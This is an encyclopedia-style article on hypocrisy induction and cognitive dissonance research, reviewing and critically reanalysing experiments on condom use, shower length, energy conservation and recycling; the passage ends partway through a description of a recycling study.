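# Hypocrisy induction: changing behavior by confronting people with the gap between what they advocate and what they do

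## The idea and its origins in dissonance research (1957–1990)

Hypocrisy induction is a procedure from social psychology for getting people to do what they already believe they should do. A person publicly urges others to behave in a certain way and also recalls times when he or she failed to behave that way. Most people like to think they practice what they preach, so the contrast makes them uncomfortable, which should lead them to bring their behavior into line with their words. Elliot Aronson of the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed the procedure with his colleagues around 1990. Psychologists have since applied it to behaviors ranging from condom use to recycling.

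Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues' *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (1992) describes a simple case. During a drought, an experimenter posing as a member of the campus water conservation office stopped swimmers on their way from the pool to the showers and asked whether they were in favor of saving water. Some of those who said yes then answered a short survey, which asked whether they always turned off the water while soaping up and whether they sometimes lingered longer than necessary. They then printed their names with a thick marker on a flyer that asked other people to take shorter showers and ended "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" These swimmers took shorter showers than swimmers who had neither answered the survey nor signed the flyer.

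Signing the flyer is the advocacy step, in which a person publicly endorses a behavior. Answering the survey is the reminder step, in which the person recalls times they failed to do it. The steps can come in either order. Dickerson and colleagues called them "commitment" and "mindfulness", while more recent papers, such as *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, use the terms "normative salience" and "transgressions salience". The whole procedure is also called induced hypocrisy.

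The procedure suits behavior that people approve of but often neglect. Dickerson and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Bickman, who interviewed 500 people about litter. Of these, 94% said they favored removing it, but only 2% picked up the litter he had left outside for them to find. Simply urging people to change does not always work. When Aronson and O'Leary tested prominent signs asking for shorter showers, some people used less water, but others sabotaged the signs and took excessively long showers.

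### Festinger's theory and the one-dollar lie

Hypocrisy induction grew out of the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (1962), Festinger wrote that two pieces of knowledge are dissonant when they do not fit together psychologically, as when a person stands unprotected in the rain and is not getting wet. Dissonance is a motivating state, like hunger, and it pushes people to change their opinions, their behavior or their view of the facts until the pieces fit. Festinger added that hunger is easier to relieve, because food is almost always available, whereas an opinion or a habit may be so hard to change that the dissonance lasts for a long time.

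The best-known test is that of Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They asked what happens to a person's private opinion after he has publicly said the opposite. In their account the strength of the dissonance depends on the ratio

D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of everything the person knows that clashes with the statement, and C is the sum of everything that supports having made it. A reward for making the statement adds to C. Suppose that D is 4 and C is 1: the ratio is 0.8. A much larger reward that raises C to 12 brings the ratio down to 0.25. So a large payment should change the person's opinion less than a small one does.

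Seventy-one male students at Stanford spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant could not come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group. The $1 group's average was significantly higher than both of the others.

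One rival explanation was that the $1 students had tried harder to be convincing and had persuaded themselves in the process. But Festinger and Carlsmith had recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored the $20 students slightly higher on all five measures of effort and persuasiveness. The sample is a weaker point of the study. The analysis covers 20 students per group and excludes 11 others. Seven of those 11 were in the $1 condition, and two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. Students who would not lie for a dollar may also have been students whose opinions would not have changed, so excluding them may have made the effect look somewhat larger.

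Psychologists now call this method induced compliance. People argue for a position they reject, and the researcher then measures their attitude. Later versions mostly vary how free people are to refuse instead of how much they are paid, although Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues report in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a 2024 replication in 19 countries found no effect of that freedom. Festinger explained that the simplest remedy for a false statement is to take it back, and that when people can't do so, their private opinion is the main thing left that can change.

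### Aronson's revision

Festinger held that any two clashing pieces of knowledge could produce dissonance. In the 1960s, Aronson proposed that the theory makes its clearest predictions when one of them is an expectation about oneself. Most people believe that they are good, moral and competent, and dissonance arises when they do something that contradicts this belief. According to this self-consistency account, the dissonance in the $1 experiment came from the clash between "I misled someone for a dollar" and "I am a decent person", rather than between "I said the tasks were fun" and "the tasks were dull".

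Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, objected that the revised versions of the theory no longer covered some of Festinger's own examples. A person who stands in the rain and stays dry has done nothing to be ashamed of, so under the newer versions he should feel no dissonance. They argued that the theory had become one about protecting self-esteem, an idea psychologists already held before 1957, and that nobody had shown the original to be wrong. Their objection matters for hypocrisy induction because both Festinger's version and Aronson's can explain the same result. Someone who urges others to save water but wastes it himself might start taking shorter showers because he holds two inconsistent pieces of knowledge, as Festinger's definition requires, or because he has reason to think less of himself, as Aronson's does.

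### A true statement in place of a false one

Induced compliance works only on people who start out opposed to the position they defend. That ruled it out for water conservation, which Dickerson and colleagues describe as an "apple-pie and motherhood" issue that everybody already believes in. Students who argue for saving water are saying what they think, so they feel no dissonance. If they argued for wasting it instead, they might come to believe their own argument, which would undermine the conservation effort.

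Aronson and his colleagues kept the public statement but made it sincere. The conflict now comes from the speaker's memory of not doing what she has told others to do. On the self-consistency account, this is enough to produce dissonance even though she hasn't lied, because being a hypocrite is inconsistent with seeing herself as a person of integrity.

Dissonance does not settle how a person will get rid of it, however. A swimmer who has signed the flyer and admitted to lingering in the shower has several ways out:

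- She can change the behavior and take shorter showers.
- She can change the attitude and decide that saving water is less of a duty than she had thought.
- She can play the matter down, for instance by telling herself that a few minutes of hot water make no difference in a drought.
- She can deny the lapse and persuade herself that her showers were short all along.

The procedure makes some of these responses harder than others. Her name is on the flyer, so she cannot easily disown the attitude, and she has just described the lapse herself, so she cannot easily deny it. She can still change how she showers next time. But the two steps do not rule out the other responses.

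### Two precursors in energy research

Before 1990, two groups of researchers had each tried something close to one half of the procedure. Kantola, Syme and Campbell (1984), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation*, worked with households in Perth, Western Australia, that had ducted air conditioning. In a first interview, 97% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that saving electricity was their personal duty. The researchers selected people who agreed and whose households used more energy than the average for their size, and put one of four letters in each mailbox. The dissonance letter told the household that it was a high consumer, reminded it that the respondent had called saving electricity a duty, and enclosed tips on how to do it. The feedback letter was the same but did not mention duty. The remaining households got either the tips alone or a thank-you. The researchers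 then read the meters for four weeks. The table gives average consumption in kilowatt-hours, adjusted for the household's use over the previous year.

| Letter | Households | First two weeks | Second two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance (duty, high use, tips) | 31 | 256 | 383 |
| Feedback (high use, tips) | 32 | 289 | 416 |
| Tips only | 30 | 285 | 382 |
| Thank-you only | 25 | 297 | 432 |

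In the first two weeks, a few lines in a letter led the dissonance group to use about 14% less electricity than the thank-you group, and less than the other two groups as well. The effect was brief, and in the following two weeks, which were hotter, households given only tips used just as little.

Some people in the dissonance group may have eased the contradiction by relaxing their attitude instead of using less electricity. In the follow-up interviews, 61% of that group still strongly agreed that saving electricity was their duty, against 76% to 87% in the other groups, though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .07). The interviews also give reason to be wary of self-reports, since 65% of the feedback group said that they had tried to cut their use but the meters showed no significant saving. Kantola and colleagues named the main gap in their design.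 They had no group that was reminded of its duty without being told that its consumption was high, so the reminder alone could have produced the effect. The Perth respondents also hadn't advocated anything in public, but had only agreed with a statement in an interview.

Michael Pallak and his colleagues, in the American Midwest, had done nearly the reverse and asked for a public commitment without bringing up past failures. Shippee and Gregory (1982), in *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation*, describe the first of these experiments, by Pallak and Cummings (1976). Residents who volunteered for an energy-saving program learned that their names would appear in the local newspaper. Others made a private commitment, and a third group served as controls. The public group used less gas and electricity than either of the others, although the newspaper never printed the names. In *Commitment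 and Energy Conservation* (1980), Pallak, Cook and Sullivan reported that the effect persisted after the homeowners learned that the study was over and that their commitment would not become public. According to *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City*, a summary of this work, public commitment lowered energy use by 10–20% after a month, and meter readings still showed the change over a year. Private commitment brought no significant saving. Pallak and his coauthors reported smaller increases in use rather than cuts, so the 10–20% is probably a difference between groups.

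That effect lasted far longer than the one in Perth, and it came without any reminder of hypocrisy. Pallak's team also found savings without publicity. The National Academies' *Individuals and Households as Energy Users* describes a study in which seventeen Iowa homeowners noted their appliance use twice a day and read their meters every week. After a month they were using 13% less electricity than sixteen households that kept no log, and the savings continued for almost a year. Paying attention to one's own conduct may therefore have an effect by itself, though the study included only 33 households.

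More publicity does not always lead to more conservation. Shippee and Gregory ran newspaper advertisements about small firms in Jackson, Michigan, that had joined an energy conservation program. Firms that were only named used 30% less natural gas than in the year before. Firms whose actual savings were also published used 1% more, and firms with no advertisement used 15% more. Electricity use did not differ between the groups. Some owners whose savings were published felt trapped or gave up, yet as a group they estimated their savings more generously than owners of firms that were only named. Shippee and Gregory suspected a defensive distortion, which would be an example of escaping dissonance through denial. The finding is only suggestive because each group had just five or six firms.

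### The 2 × 2 design and effect size

If a public commitment can change behavior, and a reminder can too, then people who go through both steps might change simply because they have had two nudges. Aronson's idea is stronger than that: the discomfort should come from the combination. To test it, researchers cross the steps in a 2 × 2 design, with advocacy (yes or no) and reminder (yes or no). This gives four groups: both steps, advocacy only, reminder only, and neither. In an invented example, the researchers count how many bottles the average student recycles in a semester:

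| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No advocacy | 40 | 43 |
| Advocacy | 42 | 50 |

Advocacy alone adds 2 bottles and the reminder alone adds 3. Students who went through both steps recycle 50 bottles, 5 more than the 45 expected if the two effects simply added up. The extra 5 bottles are the interaction, which equals the effect of the reminder among students who advocated minus its effect among those who did not: (50 − 42) − (43 − 40) = 5. The hypocrisy explanation predicts an interaction of this shape. A statistical test then has to show that it is larger than chance would readily produce.

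To compare results measured in bottles, minutes or kilowatt-hours, psychologists often use the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (roughly, the typical spread of individuals within the groups). If the pooled standard deviation in the example is 20 bottles, the group with both steps differs from the group with neither by d = (50 − 40) / 20 = 0.5. With bell-shaped distributions, the average student in the first group would recycle more than about 69% of the students in the second. Psychologists commonly treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The difference between the $1 and $20 students in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment is about 0.7. A large d relative to the untreated group is not enough to show that both steps are necessary. People who go through both must also change more than those who only advocate and those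 who only remember.

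## The first experiments: condom use and shower length (1991–1994)

Aronson first used the procedure to promote condoms. In the 1980s he helped the University of California, Santa Cruz, with a campaign to get its students to protect themselves against AIDS. He later described the campaign to a journalist, whose article Isegoria's *The Power of Hypocrisy* (2009) quotes. Before the campaign, about 17% of sexually active students used condoms regularly. Frightening advertisements, pamphlets and conferences raised the figure to 19%. Aronson then directed a short film that made condoms look like part of foreplay. After students had seen it, the figure rose to 60%, but two months later it had fallen to 20%. He concluded that the students should be persuading others to use condoms, rather than being persuaded themselves.

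Over the next few years, Aronson and his colleagues ran three experiments with the 2 × 2 design. They measured students' intentions to use condoms, whether students bought any, and how long swimmers ran the shower.

### A speech for high school students

Aronson, Fried and Stone reported the first experiment in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (1991). Forty men and forty women, all students, took part in four groups of 20. Each student used a list of facts about AIDS to write a short speech arguing that people should use condoms every time they have sex. Half then delivered the speech to a video camera, believing that high school students would watch it as part of an AIDS prevention program. The others only rehearsed it to themselves. Before delivering or rehearsing it, half of the speakers and half of the rehearsers had described times when they had failed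 to use a condom. Finally, all the students reported how often they had used condoms and how often they intended to use them in the future.

Every student wrote a speech advocating condom use, so the experiment compared arguing for condoms in front of an audience with arguing for them in private. Students who both recalled their own failures to use condoms and gave their speech on camera showed a significantly larger rise from past use to intended use than the other three groups.

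The way the researchers measured this rise makes it harder to interpret. They subtracted past use from intended use, and they asked about both after the two steps. Suppose two students each plan to use condoms 90% of the time. One remembers using them 60% of the time, while the other, who has just listed her failures, puts her past use at 40%. The first student's score improves by 30 points and the second's by 50. Reports of past use did differ a good deal between the groups, so some of the apparent rise in intentions may have come from students recalling their past use more candidly.

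Aronson and colleagues would count that candor as a benefit, since they also concluded that the procedure reduced denial, or students' tendency to play down their own risk. But the experiment did not measure denial separately, and being more honest about the past is not the same as having a stronger intention to use condoms.

### Condoms at a discount

In a study published in 1994, Stone, Aronson and colleagues repeated the design with 72 heterosexual students, this time also letting them buy condoms at a large discount after the session. Aronson, as quoted by Isegoria, recalled that the researchers paid each student $5 and that on the way out the students passed a woman in a nurse's uniform selling the condoms. Some of those who had gone through both steps spent the whole $5.

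Dickerson and colleagues, who described this experiment before its publication, reported that 83% of the hypocrisy group bought condoms, significantly more than in each of the other three groups. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 18 students, and 15 in the hypocrisy group bought condoms. In a standard chi-square test, which compares proportions, this would be significantly higher than another group's result only if at most 9 of that group's 18 students had bought condoms. So the share of buyers in each of the other groups was probably no more than 50%, at least 33 percentage points, or six students, below the hypocrisy group.

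Of the three early experiments, this one most clearly supports the idea that the two steps work in combination. Students who both gave the speech and recalled their lapses bought condoms more often than students who did only one of these. Researchers could also observe the purchases, so the result does not depend on students' memory or honesty, although buying condoms does not show that the students used them.

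The researchers telephoned the participants of both experiments three months later to ask about condom use. Eitel and Friend (1999) write in *Reducing Denial and Sexual Risk Behaviors in College Students* that in both cases the hypocrisy group reported somewhat more condom use than the others, but that the difference was not significant (p < .12 in the second experiment). They attribute this to the small follow-up groups, which had only 11 to 14 people each.

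Aronson's account to the journalist is much more favorable. He said that at both three and six months, 65 to 70% of the students who had been through the procedure were using condoms every time they had sex, compared with 17% before the campaign. This comparison is weak because the 17% came from a survey of students in general, while Aronson recruited his participants at the campus health center, where students may already have been more concerned about their health. The percentage is also imprecise because the groups were so small. If 8 of 12 students in a group always use condoms, the true rate among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The fair comparison is with students who went through one step or neither, and the published difference between those students and the ones who went through the full procedure was too small to distinguish from chance.

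### Timing the showers

Dickerson and colleagues remarked that researchers cannot follow people into the bedroom but can follow them into the shower room of a public sports facility. In an experiment published in 1992, they tried to avoid the problem of self-reports by choosing a behavior that a stranger could watch.

They studied 80 women who had been swimming in the campus pool. A second experimenter, also a student, sunbathed by the back door of the locker room. When a swimmer agreed to talk to the first experimenter, who said she was from the water conservation office, the first experimenter scratched her knee as a signal. The second experimenter then went inside and began to shower, so she did not know which of the four treatments the swimmer was about to receive. The shower room was open, with 13 showerheads and usually several people in it, and she drew no attention. Using a waterproof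 watch, she timed how long each swimmer had the water running, and she noted whether the swimmer turned it off while soaping or shampooing. She left her own shower running so that she would not set an example by turning it off.

All 80 swimmers had said they favored saving water, including the 20 in the control group, who then went through neither step. A very large sign in the shower room already had instructions to take shorter showers and turn the water off while soaping up. The control group therefore shows how people behaved under an ordinary publicity campaign. All the swimmers who answered the survey admitted that they sometimes lingered in the shower and did not always turn the water off.

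| Group (20 swimmers each) | Mean shower (seconds) | Standard deviation | Saved against control (seconds) | Turned water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step (control) | 301.8 | 142.3 | – | 7 |
| Reminder only | 248.3 | 146.1 | 53.5 | 14 |
| Advocacy only | 241.1 | 104.1 | 60.7 | 14 |
| Both steps | 220.5 | 100.6 | 81.3 | 14 |

Swimmers who had gone through both steps ran the water for 81 seconds less than the control group, a saving of 27%. To express this as an effect size, one first pools the two standard deviations:

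√[(142.3² + 100.6²) / 2] ≈ 123 seconds

Then d = 81.3 / 123 ≈ 0.66, which is between medium and large by the usual convention. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of d is approximately

√(2/20 + 0.66²/80) ≈ 0.325

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.30 (1.96 standard errors in each direction), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The difference Dickerson and colleagues found was only just significant (p < .05).

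They found no significant interaction between the two steps, however. The reminder alone saved 53.5 seconds and advocacy alone saved 60.7. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would have saved about 114 seconds and the average shower would have lasted 188 seconds. It actually lasted 220.5. The interaction is

(220.5 − 241.1) − (248.3 − 301.8) = −20.6 + 53.5 = +32.9 seconds

If the two steps together shortened showers by more than the sum of their separate effects, this number would be negative. It is positive, so each step did less when the other was present. The 95% interval for the interaction, calculated from the standard deviations in the table, runs from roughly −78 to +144 seconds, which includes substantial effects in either direction. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the steps reinforce each other.

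The paper's table of means gives 241.1 seconds for the advocacy-only group, but its text gives 247.7. The second figure is probably correct, because it reproduces the overall test statistic that Dickerson and colleagues report (F = 1.48), whereas 241.1 gives 1.54. The choice makes little difference, because the savings from the two single steps add up to more than the combination saved with either figure (108 seconds using 247.7, 114 using 241.1).

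The data on turning off the water give even less support for an added effect of combining the two steps. Fourteen of the 20 swimmers in each of the three treated groups turned it off, compared with 7 of 20 in the control group, so either step alone doubled the number and adding the other changed nothing. This measure does have a ceiling, because adding seven swimmers for each step to the control group's seven would give 21, one more than the group's size. But only 14 swimmers in the combined group turned off the water, which left room for six more.

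### Does only the combination work?

The purchase experiment fits the prediction that only the condition with both steps can arouse dissonance, but the shower experiment doesn't, because the groups that went through only one step also seem to have saved water. Later authors have often described the three experiments as if they agreed. Fointiat (2008), in *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, made this prediction and wrote that the results supported it in all three.

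Dickerson and colleagues correctly reported that only the group with both steps took significantly shorter showers than the control group. This doesn't show that the single steps failed, as a reader may assume, because one comparison can be significant and another nonsignificant even when the effects are nearly equal. Dickerson and colleagues also compared the combined group directly with each single-step group and found no significant difference. Showers in the combined group were 21 seconds shorter than after advocacy alone and 28 seconds shorter than after the reminder alone (d is only about 0.2 in both cases). An experiment needs almost 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

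Dickerson and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that each step alone might also have made swimmers feel somewhat hypocritical. A swimmer who signed "If I can do it, so can you!" might have remembered her own long showers without a survey to prompt her. A swimmer in the reminder-only group had just told the experimenter that she favored saving water, and then had to admit that she wasted it. Both might have felt a milder dissonance than swimmers who went through the full procedure. On this view, mild dissonance is enough to make a swimmer turn off the tap while she soaps, an easy and obvious way to show good faith, but it takes stronger dissonance to make her shorten the shower as well.

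The explanation is plausible and fits the order of the four averages. But the single-step groups were meant to show what happens without hypocrisy, and they cannot show that if they involved hypocrisy too. The researchers would have counted it as support for dissonance if those swimmers had showered as long as the control group, yet they also attributed the swimmers' shorter showers to dissonance. Avoiding this problem would require measuring the discomfort separately, or removing it and seeing whether the behavior changes back. Dickerson and colleagues called for experiments of that kind, partly because they could not rule out that the steps had merely reminded people of water conservation.

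The condom experiments handled the single steps differently. The advocacy-only students gave a speech based on a list of facts, without a line like "if I can do it", and the experimenters did not ask them whether they had always followed the advice. That may be why the single steps had less effect on condom purchases than on showers. But this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the behavior, the setting and the length of the procedure.

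The experiments also differed in the order of the steps. In the 1991 experiment and the shower experiment, people recalled their failures before advocating the behavior. In the condom sale experiment, as Aronson recalls it, the students made their videos first and then answered questions about their own behavior. Fointiat gives that order for all three experiments, but the swimmers in the shower experiment did the steps in reverse.

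The order of the speech and the reminder could matter. Someone who hears the reminder first knows while she is speaking that she falls short of her own advice and can choose her words accordingly, while someone who speaks first learns this too late to change what she said. None of the three experiments compared the two orders, but the procedure had the expected effect in both.

### From intention to use

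Aronson had originally wanted to change condom use, and showers were a stand-in for it. It was still unclear whether the procedure makes people use condoms, so several researchers waited longer and asked participants about their actual use.

In 1994 a graduate student at Michigan State University repeated the 1991 procedure for a master's thesis. She corrected the main flaw in the original measure by asking about sexual behavior before the two steps and again a month later. Her seven questions about the past month covered condom use, number of partners and how carefully the students had chosen them. The 171 undergraduates who completed both sessions were divided among the same four groups.

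Students who had both given the speech and recalled their lapses did not reduce their risk more than the others. The result closest to statistical significance was that students who had given the speech reported slightly more risk afterwards than students who had not (p = .07). Half of the students had the same risk score both times, 27% had a lower score the second time, and 23% had a higher one.

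This study failed to find the effect in a sample more than twice as large as the original, but it has weaknesses of its own. About a quarter of the students had not had sex in the past year and could hardly become more careful, although accounting for this did not change the result. A month is also a short time to observe something that may happen only a few times. And every student began with a long questionnaire about AIDS and their own sexual behavior, so even the control group received something like a reminder. But if the questionnaire had made everyone feel hypocritical, risk would probably have fallen in all the groups, and it did not.

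The most encouraging evidence on condom use comes from Eitel and Friend. They studied 150 sexually active students at a state university in the northeastern United States who had never taken an HIV test. One group of 45 made what they thought was a video for high school students, then marked which of 15 situations that get in the way of condom use, such as forgetting to buy condoms, they had experienced. A second group of 57 received information about the typical risk behavior of students at their university and compared it with their own. The remaining 48 only answered questionnaires. Afterwards, everyone received $3 and could buy condoms for ten cents each. The experimenter left the room, and the students took the condoms they wanted and made their own change from a bowl.

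Students in the hypocrisy group planned to use condoms 93% of the time on average, compared with 84% in each of the other groups, an effect of about d = 0.4 against the control group. They also scored lower on a scale of denial, although that difference is less secure. Eitel and Friend report p-values from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and the difference in denial would not be significant with the more common two-tailed test.

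Purchases, however, did not rise. The hypocrisy group bought 2.2 condoms per person, the information group 1.8 and the control group 2.5. Eitel and Friend point out that they offered only the brand sold at the student health center, whereas students in the 1994 experiment could choose from 14. The choice of measure may also have mattered, because Stone and colleagues compared the number of buyers, while Eitel and Friend compared the average number of condoms bought per person. Individual purchases ranged from none to 30, and a single student who buys 30 raises the average of a group of 48 by 0.6. Such a noisy measure could easily hide a difference in the number of buyers, but the result does not support the earlier finding either.

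Two months later Eitel and Friend telephoned the students, reached about 95 of the 150, and asked again about their sexual behavior. They scored risky behavior on a scale where 0 is the average of the whole sample and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The hypocrisy group's score had fallen from 0.20 to −0.56, while the control group's had risen from −0.27 to about 0 and the information group's from 0.11 to 0.37. By then the hypocrisy group reported significantly less risky behavior than either of the other groups.

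Part of this change may be a statistical accident. The hypocrisy group started nearly half a standard deviation above the control group, and groups that happen to start high tend to drift back toward the average. But the hypocrisy group ended below the control group, which drift alone would not be expected to produce. A more serious limitation is that Eitel and Friend had no groups that completed only one of the two steps, so the speech alone or the list of failures alone could have produced their result. Different experimenters also ran the hypocrisy and information sessions, so the students may have responded partly to the experimenter.

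Two more recent projects followed up with students after the laboratory or online session had ended. Starosta (2014), in *Health promotion*, tested a similar procedure online with 422 college women. They reconstructed the previous month's drinking and condom use, weighed the pros and cons of using or not using a condom on each occasion, and then wrote an essay urging high school girls to use condoms. The control group did the same exercises about binge drinking. This is a stricter comparison than an untreated group, because both groups reflected on their own conduct and advised younger girls. Immediately afterwards, the women in the condom group had stronger intentions to use condoms and more favorable attitudes toward them. Among the 216 women who answered again after three months, the two groups no longer differed in attitudes, intentions or behavior. If the 216 were split evenly, the study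 had a good chance of detecting a lasting effect of about d = 0.4 but could have missed a smaller one.

Benson (2015), in *Hypocrisy Induction to Increase College Students’ Condom Use*, an undergraduate thesis at Bates College, describes two experiments, one in person and one over the internet. A month after each experiment, students who had gone through the procedure were still more motivated to practice safe sex than the control group, but their condom use had not increased.

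The table separates the three outcomes for all six projects.

| Study | Intention or motivation | Purchase | Reported behavior later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aronson and colleagues (1991) | Higher | Not measured | Not significantly different at 3 months |
| Stone and colleagues (1994) | Higher | 83% bought, more than in any other group | Not significantly different at 3 months |
| Michigan State thesis (1994) | Not compared | Not measured | No greater fall in risk at 1 month |
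| Eitel and Friend (1999) | Higher | No difference | Less risk at 2 months |
| Starosta (2014) | Higher at first, no difference at 3 months | Not measured | No difference at 3 months |
| Benson (2015), two experiments | Higher at 1 month | Not measured | No increase in use at 1 month |

The procedure raised intentions in every study that compared them soon afterwards. One study found an increase in purchases and another did not, and only Eitel and Friend found a significant change in later behavior. Sample size cannot fully explain this pattern, because the Michigan State and online studies followed more people than Eitel and Friend did.

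One likely reason is that forming an intention takes no effort and buying condoms takes a moment, while using them consistently requires a decision on every occasion, weeks or months after the session and with a partner who did not take part in it. Intentions are still relevant, though. Among the women in Starosta's study, those with better attitudes after the session used condoms more at the follow-up, and their intentions accounted for the connection. The link between intention and use was also stronger in the condom group than in the drinking group. The procedure may help some people carry out their plans without noticeably changing the group average.

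### Measuring private behavior

All the figures on condom use come from the students' own reports, and hypocrisy induction makes such reports especially hard to trust. A student who has urged teenagers on video to use condoms every time has a new reason not to admit that she still doesn't, because changing her answer to the interviewer is an easier way to appear consistent than changing her behavior. Students in the control group don't have this reason, so any such exaggeration would make the procedure look more effective than it is.

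Aronson tried to reduce the problem by having someone cold-call the students with a survey that made no mention of the original session. Eitel and Friend describe no attempt to disguise the connection between their interview and the earlier session, and the interview ended with a full explanation of the experiment. They gave the students a standard questionnaire that detects a tendency to give socially approved answers, and the scores were unrelated to any of their measures. This is evidence against a general habit of painting oneself in a good light, but weaker evidence against a desire to appear consistent that the procedure itself created.

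The reminder step can distort reports in the opposite direction. In the 1991 experiment, students who had just listed their lapses described their past differently from students who had not. If they were still more candid at the follow-up, they might report more unprotected sex than the control group even if both groups behaved the same way, which could hide a real improvement. Asking everyone about past behavior before the session corrects the baseline reports but not the follow-up reports, and it reintroduces the problem that the questions may themselves act as a reminder.

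Eitel and Friend suggested counting sexually transmitted infections instead, which does not depend on the students' honesty. Few students catch an infection within a few months, so this would require a much larger sample, which they thought researchers would probably have to recruit at a clinic.

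## Tests of why it works (1995–1997)

The condom and shower experiments suggested that the procedure changes behavior, but they could not show that dissonance was the reason. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledged that the survey and flyer might simply have made the swimmers think about water conservation. In *Hypocrisy, Misattribution, and Dissonance Reduction*, Fried and Aronson (1995) tested whether the change depends on discomfort. In *When Exemplification Fails*, Stone, Wiegand and colleagues (1997) tested whether people insist on correcting the hypocritical behavior or settle for some other good deed.

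### Four explanations

On Aronson's self-consistency account, people change because hypocrisy contradicts their picture of themselves as honest. Three other explanations were available by the mid-1990s.

Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio published their "New Look" at dissonance in 1984. Researchers had repeatedly found that induced compliance changed attitudes only under certain conditions. People had to agree freely to make the false statement and be unable to take it back, and the statement had to have an unwanted result they could have foreseen. In a 1970 version of the one-dollar experiment, for instance, Cooper and Worchel found that students came to like the dull task only when the person they lied to believed them.

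Cooper and Fazio concluded that these conditions were the cause of dissonance. In their model, a person notices that his action has led to something unwanted and asks who is to blame. He holds himself responsible, and feels dissonance, only if he acted freely and could have foreseen the result. Changing his attitude helps because it makes the result acceptable. If he comes to believe the task was fun, for example, he no longer thinks he misled anyone. In this model, inconsistency matters only because acting against one's beliefs so often has unwanted consequences. Scher and Cooper (1989) tried to separate inconsistency from consequences and found dissonance whenever an action had unwanted consequences, whether or not it agreed with the person's attitude. However, the 2024 replication found no effect of the freedom to refuse, which weakened one part of the support for the model.

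Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory (1988), like Aronson's theory, starts from a threat to the self, but it allows more ways of dealing with that threat. Steele argued that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so someone who has behaved badly in one respect can recover by thinking of, or demonstrating, an unrelated good quality.

In one of Steele's experiments, students rated record albums, chose between two that they liked about equally, and then rated the albums again. After such a choice, people usually think better of the album they took and worse of the one they gave up, which makes the decision more comfortable. Business students who put on a white lab coat before the second rating showed this shift, but science students in the same coat did not. Steele thought the coat, though unrelated to the records, reminded the science students of something they valued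 in themselves, so the choice no longer bothered them.

Aronson's and Steele's accounts also differ on the role of self-esteem. Aronson's implies that people who think highly of themselves should be more disturbed by their own hypocrisy, because it contradicts a higher expectation, while Steele's implies that they should be less disturbed, because they have more good qualities to fall back on.

The simplest explanation is priming, which involves no discomfort. Giving a speech about recycling and answering questions about it both bring a favorable attitude to mind, and attitudes that come to mind easily influence behavior more. In a 1976 experiment by Snyder and Swann, men's attitudes toward affirmative action predicted how they judged a mock sex-discrimination case only if they had thought about those attitudes beforehand. Priming can also explain why people who go through both steps would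 change the most, since two reminders should work better than one.

The table shows how the predictions differ.

| Explanation | What produces the change | If people blame their discomfort on something else | If people can either fix the behavior or do an unrelated good deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Conflict between the hypocrisy and an honest self-image | Less change | Most fix the behavior |
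| New Look | Responsibility for a foreseeable bad result | Less change | Most fix the behavior, since the good deed does not undo the result |
| Self-affirmation | Threat to overall self-worth | Less change | Either will do |
| Priming | An attitude that is easier to recall | No difference | Most fix the behavior |

### Where the discomfort seems to come from

Festinger had compared dissonance to hunger without direct evidence that it was a bodily state. Psychologists first looked for such evidence in research on learning, where a strong drive usually helps with easy tasks and interferes with hard ones. The results were mixed. Waterman and Katkin (1967) found that dissonance helped people learn a simple task but did not hurt them on a complex one, while Pallak and Pittman (1972) found that it hurt them on a complex task but did not help on a simple one.

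Zanna and Cooper (1974) had more success with misattribution, which means leading people to blame their discomfort on something irrelevant. Students took an inert pill, supposedly for a separate study, and then wrote an essay in favor of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, a policy they opposed. The experimenters told some students that the pill would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and others that it had no side effects. Among students who had freely agreed to write the essay, average support for the ban on a 31-point scale was 9.1 when they expected no side effects, 3.4 when they expected the pill to make them tense, and 13.4 when they expected it to relax them. Students who expected to feel tense could blame the pill for their tension, while those who felt tense despite expecting to relax had reason to think that something was seriously bothering them.

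Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) then changed the arousal itself by giving some students a mild sedative and others a mild stimulant, while telling them that the pill would have no effect. The sedated students barely changed their attitudes after writing the essay, and those given the stimulant changed them more than usual.

All of these studies used induced compliance. Nobody had shown that people feel the same kind of discomfort when they sincerely advocate something and are reminded of times they failed to do it themselves.

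### Fried and Aronson's recycling experiment

Fried and Aronson used misattribution to find out. Their 2 × 2 design differed from the one in the condom and shower experiments. Every student composed a speech in favor of recycling and delivered it on video, supposedly for use in promoting recycling programs. The experimenters then varied two things:

- Half of the students also listed recent occasions when they had failed to recycle. The other half went through the advocacy step alone.
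- Within each half, some students answered questions about the laboratory, such as its lighting, temperature and noise, and how these might have affected them. The questions invited them to put any unease down to the room.

Afterwards, the experimenters asked the students to help a local recycling organization by making phone calls. They recorded who volunteered and how much time each student offered.

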